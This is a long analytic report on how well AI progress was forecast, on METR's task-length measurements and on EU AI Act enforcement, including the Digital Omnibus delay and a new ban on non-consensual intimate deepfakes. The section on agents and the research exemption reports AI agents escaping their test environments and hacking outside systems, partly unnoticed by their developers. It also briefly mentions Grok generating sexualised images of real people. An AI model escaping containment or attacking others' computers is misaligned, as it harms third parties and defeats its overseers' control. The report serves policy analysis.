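The heads of AI companies, by contrast, mostly predicted progress too early. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers should have expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18. The results look worse on the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that records prominent predictions. It had settled five by September 2026, and four of those had missed their dates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

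These two assessments are compatible because the ledger counts a prediction as a miss whether the event came a few months or many years late, while Todd considers how late it was. The ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are in general.

Some leaders' predicted dates keep moving later, which makes them hard to score. According to a comment on Todd's earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, Amodei predicted something close to human-level general AI within two to three years, and 20 months later he was still predicting it within two to three years. Other bold claims did better. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as expecting world-class AI mathematicians within a year. Todd names Schmidt, whose forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy", as one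 of the few people who foresaw the mathematical results of 2026.

Forecasts of sudden economic change have also been premature so far. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. Some respondents to the 2025 survey predicted that job losses would cause a surge in public concern, but neither the surge nor losses on that scale occurred. AI companies' revenue grew much faster than expected during the same period, but customers' spending on AI had not yet produced a large change in the national figures.

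### Early answers and hindsight

Researchers can usually identify forecasts that were too low sooner than forecasts that were too high. The best score on a benchmark cannot fall, so a forecast for the end of 2026 is known to be too low as soon as the score passes it, but cannot be called too high until the year is over. Scoring forecasts before their dates, as Todd did in October 2026, therefore overstates the share that were too low. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but in October it was too early to tell.

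The 2025 survey avoids this problem because all its forecasts came due on the same day, and its errors were the most evenly balanced. However, its respondents expected much faster progress than typical experts do, so the survey cannot show that the experts' apparent bias comes only from early scoring. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament and the size of the FrontierMath error suggest that much of the bias is real.

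The choice of questions also affects how often experts underestimate AI progress. Researchers prefer to ask about skills that a computer can score, because the answers are clear and easy to obtain. AI developers can train their models on such tasks for the same reason. Experts asked mainly about these skills will therefore underestimate progress more often than experts asked about messy office work.

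Hindsight can also make one trend look like the obvious choice. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer multiply by a constant factor each year. The best FrontierMath score was 2% shortly before the end of 2024 and 40.7% a year later. Extending that growth in the odds for another nine months gives a forecast of about 91% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24% by the end of 2024, and measuring growth from that score gives a forecast of only about 55%. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have defended either starting score.

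### Correcting an expert median

The simplest correction is to update the starting value and keep the experts' growth rate. For the 80% time horizon, the regulator would start from the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May and double it every seven months. That gives about 6.6 hours at the end of 2026, nearly twice the experts' forecast of 3.4. Todd had predicted about six hours and in October considered that on track. This correction can overshoot if the regulator makes it just after an unusually large jump, so it works best when based on several recent results.

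A regulator should also compare the expert median with an extended trend, since the medians in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than extending the trend. When the two disagree, the experts' written reasons may show whether they know of an obstacle or have missed recent data. For skills that a computer can score, the regulator can plan for the experts' faster forecasts as well as the median. Even the faster forecasts might be too slow. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected scores of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030, and on Todd's figures AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

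Scaling up the progress in every forecast by the same factor would make some forecasts much worse. In the 2025 survey, the Cybench score rose 1.74 times as far as the median forecaster expected. Applying that factor to the expected gain on SWE-bench Verified would have raised the forecast from 88%, which was already too high, to slightly above 100%. It would also have increased the error in the forecast of public concern. For *AI 2027*, the regulator would have had to make the dates later instead of earlier.

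Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Steinhardt's machine learning researchers improved within a year, and Todd's forecasts became more accurate after he changed his method at the end of 2025. The panel's superforecasters had previously predicted slower progress than the experts, but by spring 2026 they gave an earlier median date for AI to handle eight-hour software tasks. A regulator who corrected new forecasts based on the errors of 2022 would be correcting for mistakes that the forecasters had already taken into account.

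The right correction also depends on what the law covers. A regulator setting duties for the most advanced models needs to know what those models can do, which is what experts have underestimated most. A rule on hiring software depends more on what employers buy and use, and forecasts of that have been closer. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%.

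## August 2026: task-length trends and the start of EU enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. A forecaster predicting those models' abilities a year or more ahead had one trend that was easy to extend to a calendar date, the length of the tasks that AI models can finish without help. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, has published measurements of it since March 2025. The trend gave a good forecast for August 2026, but by then METR's tasks were almost too easy for the best models, and METR could no longer measure those models reliably.

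### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete it as fast as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI models get. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that for 29% of them METR had no valid human times and used an expert's value instead.

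METR then runs each AI model on each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For the success curve, METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is much shorter if the slope is shallow. With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 0.6, it is only about 1.2 hours.

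Both horizons come from one curve, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) points out in a January note on the metric's limits that a model's 80% horizon can get shorter when the model improves on the hardest tasks, because the new successes flatten the whole curve.

A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% time horizon doesn't mean even odds on every task that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on capable newcomers. Someone who already knows a company's code might finish much faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee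 or a freelancer could do in two hours.

To find the trend, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a line on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a horizon of *H*0 at time *t*0 becomes

*H*(*t*) = *H*0 × 2^((*t* − *t*0)/*d*)

METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the individual horizons. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR therefore observed the exponential growth in its results rather than assuming it.

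### A forecast from early 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February 2025, had a time horizon of a little under an hour, rounded here to one hour. Its release was 17.3 months before 2 August 2026. If time horizons double every seven months, that is about two and a half doublings, and the forecast is 5.5 hours. If they double every four months, it is 4.3 doublings, and the forecast is 20 hours.

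In early 2025 the longer doubling time had more evidence behind it. METR (2026), describing an enlarged task set in January, recalls that its first data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. There were signs of faster growth in 2024, but few models to judge it by. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer period. Forecasts could also overestimate progress. In the same post, ryan_greenblatt recalls having seen fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5's horizon was barely more than a quarter of that.

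The table compares both forecasts with METR's estimates for models released along the way.

| Date | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |
| 2 August 2026 | 5.5 hours | 20 hours | none for the newest models |

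The four-month forecast was close for the first two models and too low for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 gap may be partly noise, because the model's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes the four-month forecast but not the seven-month one.

METR's last estimate before the deadline was for Anthropic's Mythos, on 8 May 2026. That day it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which suggests that Mythos was at or near that limit. In mid-August it still had no time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. An evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it has the staff to cover only some releases. The seven-month forecast was clearly too low by then, but nobody could check the 20-hour figure because it was above the range METR could measure reliably.

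### A January forecast and METR's November update

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model was then Opus 4.5, at about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by year-end. Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

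Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, after only two and a half months of further progress. Cotra didn't take that number literally and looked at the tasks themselves. METR estimated that 19 of the software engineering tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. That would take about three doublings from 12 hours, or one every three and a half months.

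Cotra also doubted that the measure would still make sense at that length. A team can plan a month of software work and divide it among its members, but an hour of debugging can't be usefully divided because each step depends on the last. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. A colleague suggested measuring how long a task would take a human team instead of one person.

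On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The tests included new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

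These figures allow an estimate of what METR could not measure in the summer. If the best models' task length on 20 November was a working week of 40 hours, then on 2 August, one doubling earlier, it was about 20 hours. Extrapolating the four-month doubling from early 2025 gives the same figure. The match is this close partly by luck, since OpenAI had released Astra some time before the update, which would make the August figure higher, and the new tasks differ from the old ones. Still, a forecast made 17 months ahead using the faster trend would have been roughly right, while one using the long-run average would have been too low by a factor of three or four.

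At the same pace, the horizon would be a little over 50 hours at the end of 2026. That is longer than the horizon to which Cotra gave a one-in-five chance in January, and half as long as the one Cotra guessed in March.

Models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in code and mathematics. It is harder to apply to questions such as which line of research to pursue. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed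 the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The writer Ramez Naam draws a much stronger conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026 to the length of real research tasks that models complete with 80% success at the two companies. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and nine minutes.

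However, the 26.7 hours is converted from scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's units, not measured by METR. METR's last 80% horizon before then was 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos in May, and one doubling every 3.6 months from there gives between six and seven hours at the start of September. Six and a half hours is still more than 30 times 12 minutes, so most of the gap remains. Part of it may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect system would never do better than 80%. METR also found that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam is right that nobody should read a 20-hour horizon as 20 hours of ordinary office work. The trend is still quite informative about software work with clear goals, which includes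 a large part of hacking.

### Why the doubling time is firmer than the hours

Most of the doubt about METR's figures concerns the length of the time horizon on a given date. The doubling time depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If METR had overestimated the time people need for every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

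METR's March note shows how much time-horizon estimates depend on the fitting method and the choice of tasks. That month, METR corrected a fitting mistake, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to another 35%. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the difference comes from a handful of optimisation problems at which Opus 4.6 is especially good. If a law had set its limit at a ten-hour horizon, Opus 4.6 would have exceeded it only when the public tasks were included.

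In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's results better than they really were, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which extends it towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

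The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that four out of five individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert estimates within a factor of four. In January, METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The longest times in a noisy list are more likely to be too high than too low, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

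*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores people's failed attempts. Counting those raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lower them. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they are. The blogger did not have the data to test for this.

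An error in the estimated task length matters less for a legal deadline than it seems to. If task length doubles every four months, someone who misjudges it by a factor of 2.3 expects the right systems about five months early or late, however far ahead the deadline is. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the deadline is. In the forecast from early 2025 to August 2026, a 10% error in the doubling time in either direction changes 20 hours to anything from 15 to 28.

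Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal progress. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data and found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. A model that goes from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted a general measure of each model's ability without converting it into hours, it followed METR's original chart almost exactly.

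The flat stretch mostly affects older models. The main problem for 2026 and later is that nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond the longest existing tasks, which take about 30 hours. Tasks of 100 hours could be barely harder than tasks of 30, or far harder, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the steady pattern to continue. They also found that repeated runs add less evidence than independent runs would. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. METR needs more long tasks to learn more about long horizons.

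*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to METR's results. All four match the past data about equally well but diverge sharply in the future, so confidence in the doubling time up to now does not justify equal confidence that it will last.

### The Commission's new powers and the models it faced

On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. This was less than three months after METR warned that its tasks were running out. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

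Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to give it access to a model for evaluation, either to check compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through the model's programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can request changes, including measures to reduce a serious risk, and as a last resort can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a provider solely for refusing access.

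The year between the duties taking effect and their enforcement is short for EU law, but horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in that time. OpenAI released GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, within a week of the duties taking effect. By the time the Commission could enforce them, the best models probably had horizons of around 20 hours.

GPT-5 had to comply from its first day on the market, but slightly older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, have until August 2027. This exemption covered much of what people were using in the summer of 2025. Rapid progress then helped the regulator by making the exemption matter much less. Within a year, developers had replaced most of those models at the frontier with ones too new to qualify, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and the Mythos models.

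METR published its estimate for an early version of Mythos 86 days before the Commission could compel any developer to open a model for evaluation. Until August, the Commission, like any outside evaluator, could test such a model only with the developer's agreement. It could ask Anthropic for access but could not fine the company for declining.

The Act's duties for providers depend on placing a model on the EU market. If a developer offers its strongest model only to selected partners, or uses it only internally, the Commission may have to show that the duties apply to that model before it can use its new powers to enforce them.

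Providers also lacked a sure way to show that they complied. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models. The Commission recommends its Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that following standards would. Because of the delay in requesting standards, which is unrelated to how fast AI improved, both sides will have to argue early cases from the wording of the Act and the Code.

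Evaluations are also hard to carry out. Even METR, which has years of practice and a ready set of tasks, needs about 1,000 runs for each model, after which people check for cheating. The Commission's evaluators will care more about specific dangers than average task length, but they face the same shortage of hard tests.

### Agents and the research exemption

What AI agents did during development raised the first major question for enforcement. Over the summer, groups of agents built by leading companies escaped their test environments and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. METR briefly and independently investigated one case, a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

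OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. The article added that some lawyers argue the law doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

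Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before a company puts it on the market. Legislators wanted developers to be able to experiment without first meeting the rules for finished products. A company that was testing an unreleased model has a fair claim to the exemption, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can reply that they never planned such a test, since the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Commission can answer that an agent attacking someone else's computers is in real-world conditions, whatever its developer planned.

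Its case is stronger if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale, because the exemption is then harder to apply. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, and to report serious incidents.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that the hacking incident resulted from poor security, and that the usual talk of runaway models shifts the blame from companies to their products. They make this argument in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. If they are right, the Commission can ask whether the companies secured their test environments, without having to prove anything about the models' abilities. Greater capability still matters, because a test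 environment that was secure enough for one year's agents may not be secure enough for the next year's, but the company decides when to test them and with what protection.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models only partly fit agents. An agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and METR has to choose and adjust that software before it can measure a model. A developer can make an agent much more capable by improving the software, without adding to the training compute that triggers the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing a systemic risk, but only once someone notices the change.

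A further problem is that evaluators may test one agent at a time, while the incidents of 2026 involved groups. A single agent may fail on long tasks, but a developer can run hundreds of copies that divide a long project into short tasks. If Cotra's argument about divisible work is even partly right, a single agent's time horizon understates what the group can do.

The duty to report incidents works only if companies know about them, and several apparently did not. The Commission's toughest measures also concern the sale of models. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the EU market would not stop agents that the company runs on its own computers in California. In cases like those of the summer, the Commission would therefore have to rely on fines and on its power to demand that a provider reduce the risk.

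## The postponed EU rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing were also due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The EU moved that date to 2 December 2027 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, published nine days before the old deadline. It also gave high-risk systems in regulated products another year, until 2 August 2028. Companies and regulators were not ready for the original dates, and anyone who followed the work on technical standards could have seen this a year ahead.

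### The missing standards

The Act sets out the duties of providers of high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a provider must manage risks throughout a system's life and use training data of suitable quality, but the Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Commission expected harmonised standards to supply that detail.

According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. They were due in April 2025, which would have given companies about 15 months to apply them. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one, which the Commission set in June 2025 for two months later. By December, the law firm Taylor Wessing was reporting that the first batch was projected to arrive in the second half of 2026, at best a few weeks before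 the rules were then due to apply. The first standard, which covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development.

Companies were also waiting for guidance. In November 2025 the European Commission listed twelve sets it was still preparing, including guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and how to meet the requirements. It also promised to prioritise guidance on the research exemption, which later became important when AI agents escaped from their test environments. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports a complaint by Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel that writing such guidelines takes too long and favours established companies.

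In November 2025, the Commission reported that member states were also late in naming national authorities and the bodies that certify some systems. The Act's provisions on supervisory bodies had applied since August.

The Commission shared responsibility for the delay. When standards are missing, it can issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications". In the Omnibus's preamble, EU legislators listed these specifications and "alternative guidance" among the things that had come too late.

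### The proposal to make the date conditional

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace the fixed date with dates that depended on when it confirmed, by a decision, that enough support for compliance was available. The rules for the listed areas would apply six months after that decision, and the rules for regulated products 12 months after it. If the Commission did not adopt a decision in time, the rules would apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

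For example, a decision on 1 January 2027 would have brought the rules for hiring software into effect on 1 July 2027 and those for medical devices on 1 January 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when the rules for hiring software took effect, because the latest allowed date was less than six months away.

The condition was fairly loose, requiring only "adequate measures in support of compliance", as quoted in the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025). The firm took this to mean harmonised standards, but the Commission's explanation also mentioned common specifications and guidelines. The Commission could therefore have declared the condition met before all the standards were finished, and it would have been judging measures that it had partly written itself.

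A conditional date deals directly with the cause of the delay, and legislators don't have to pass another law if the standards are late again. But companies would have had to forecast the progress of standards committees and a decision by the Commission, and might have had only six months' notice of the result. Roccia called the timeline "clunky and uncertain" in *A view from Brussels*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

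Business groups disagreed about how to set the dates. According to Niestadt, SME United, which represents small companies, wanted the dates tied to standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates.

The legislators chose fixed dates early. The Council's draft of 23 January 2026 and the parliamentary committees' draft of 5 February both set the deadlines at the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed. Members of Parliament wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

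Choosing fixed dates over conditional ones probably delayed the rules very little. With only one standard published by October 2026, the Commission was unlikely to declare companies ready much before mid-2027 unless it relied on its own guidelines. The conditional dates would then have fallen on or near the fixed ones.

The rules will apply on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards exist, so fixed dates leave the original risk in place. The legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but they set no consequence if it doesn't. To give companies the 15 months the original plan allowed, CEN and CENELEC would have had to publish every standard by about September 2026. If six months is enough, as the Commission's proposal implied, they have until June 2027. The Commission's own guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after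 sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the Omnibus. It argued that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. This was a weak argument, since a conditional date and a fixed date are different options, and the legislators rejected the one the Commission had proposed.

### Votes and publication

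The original rules would have taken effect on 2 August 2026 if legislators had not finished the new law by then. Early that year, Roccia reported that under parliamentary officials' optimistic timetable, the new law would be in effect by late July. It took effect six days before the deadline.

The table shows the main votes in Parliament. The figures come from Niestadt, Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026), and the European Parliament's March press release and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

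| Date in 2026 | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Committees, negotiating position | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Full Parliament, negotiating position | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June | Committees, agreed text | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | Full Parliament, agreed text | 423 | 57 | 174 |

Parliament and the Council agreed on the text of the Omnibus on 7 May. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). A footnote in the law confirms that date, although the European Parliament's online timeline gives 29 May. The presidents of both institutions signed the Omnibus on 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July.

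Between March and June, opposition in the full Parliament hardly grew, but abstentions rose from 23 to 174. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* interprets this as a sign that simplification was more divisive than the result suggested. It also quotes Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the work in Parliament, telling entrepreneurs and engineers, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

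Until June, companies could not be sure which date would apply. William Fry had advised its clients to keep preparing for August 2026 because the Omnibus might not pass. Companies that followed this advice paid for compliance 16 months early, while those that waited lost nothing. Some companies may therefore be slower to prepare for the December 2027 deadline.

### The new bans and the marking of AI-generated content

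The Commission's proposal contained no new bans. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. Grok produced sexualised pictures of women and in some cases children, many of which appeared publicly on X. In January the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Council added a ban on AI systems that make such pictures to its version of the Omnibus on 13 March, and Parliament's committees proposed one on 18 March. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the Grok scandal, and Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) links it to public anger over sexualised deepfakes on social media.

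An app called DeepNude was already turning photographs of clothed women into nude images in 2019. By 2026, a general-purpose chatbot could do it within seconds on a network with hundreds of millions of users. The legislators were therefore responding more to how many people now had access to this ability than to the ability being new.

The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. The second rule for providers doesn't depend on what the provider intended the system to do, so it suits a chatbot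 like Grok much better than the Commission's 2021 approach would have.

The legislators also wrote the ban so that providers will have to improve their safeguards as filters and training methods improve, without any change to the law. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. By contrast, the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it.

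Evaluators may need to check whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material, but such a test could break the ban. The preamble therefore allows legitimate testing where national law gives the tester a defence.

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. Cooley points out that it does not exempt systems already on the market.

The date for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content also changed, but this is weaker evidence of a response to new technology. Taylor Wessing reports that a leaked draft of the Omnibus would have delayed the marking rule by a year. The Commission's published proposal gave systems already on the market six months from 2 August 2026 to comply. Parliament's committees wanted three months, CCIA Europe wanted 12, and the final law allows four. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the period as three months,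 but with the same end date of 2 December.

The legislators shortened the delay that the Commission had proposed, but still gave providers four months more than the 2024 Act did. They said providers needed the extra time to adapt without disrupting the market. Websites that offer to remove the marks from generated video and photos may still weaken the rule. Taylor Wessing noted in December 2025 that such websites already existed.

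### Which systems the delayed rules will cover

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Postponing the rules extends this exemption to systems launched during the postponement, which for the listed areas runs from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose *N* systems are on the market on the application date, and each has the same chance every month of being withdrawn or significantly redesigned. If systems last *L* months on average, the number still exempt *t* months later is

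*N* × e^(−*t*/*L*)

If the market stays the same size, a 16-month postponement multiplies the number of exempt systems on any later day by e^(16/*L*). The table applies this to 2 December 2028, one year after the new date.

| Average life of a system | Still exempt under the old date | Still exempt under the new date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% of *N* | 37% of *N* |
| 5 years | 63% of *N* | 82% of *N* |

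The postponement makes the largest proportional difference to products that change quickly, but their exemptions also end soonest. If the number of high-risk systems doubles every year, *N* is about 2.5 times as large on the new date, and the number of exempt systems grows by that factor too. The model leaves out companies that launch early to gain the exemption, and these launches would increase the number further.

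The exemption can also discourage improvements. If a provider finds that its exempt system treats some applicants unfairly, a thorough redesign could bring the system under all the high-risk rules. Whether it would depends on what counts as a significant change. In November 2025 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the related term "substantial modification".

The legislators also reduced the number of products the rules will cover in August 2028. They moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by the same date. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude software that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already offer equal protection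 and can replace parts of the Act.

They dealt with the shortage of certifying bodies more directly. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in those products, as long as they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The arguments over the delay

The Commission argued that without standards and authorities, compliance would cost more than legislators had expected. Daniel Schnurr of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, thought the extension was reasonable but doubted that the Commission had an overall digital strategy. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council, said the law would increase legal certainty and help companies grow.

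The estimated savings from the delay are modest. According to Niestadt, the Commission expected the later dates to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, while its proposal to drop companies' AI literacy duty would save €222.75 million. Most of the savings from the delay are also temporary, because companies launching new high-risk systems will face the same costs from December 2027.

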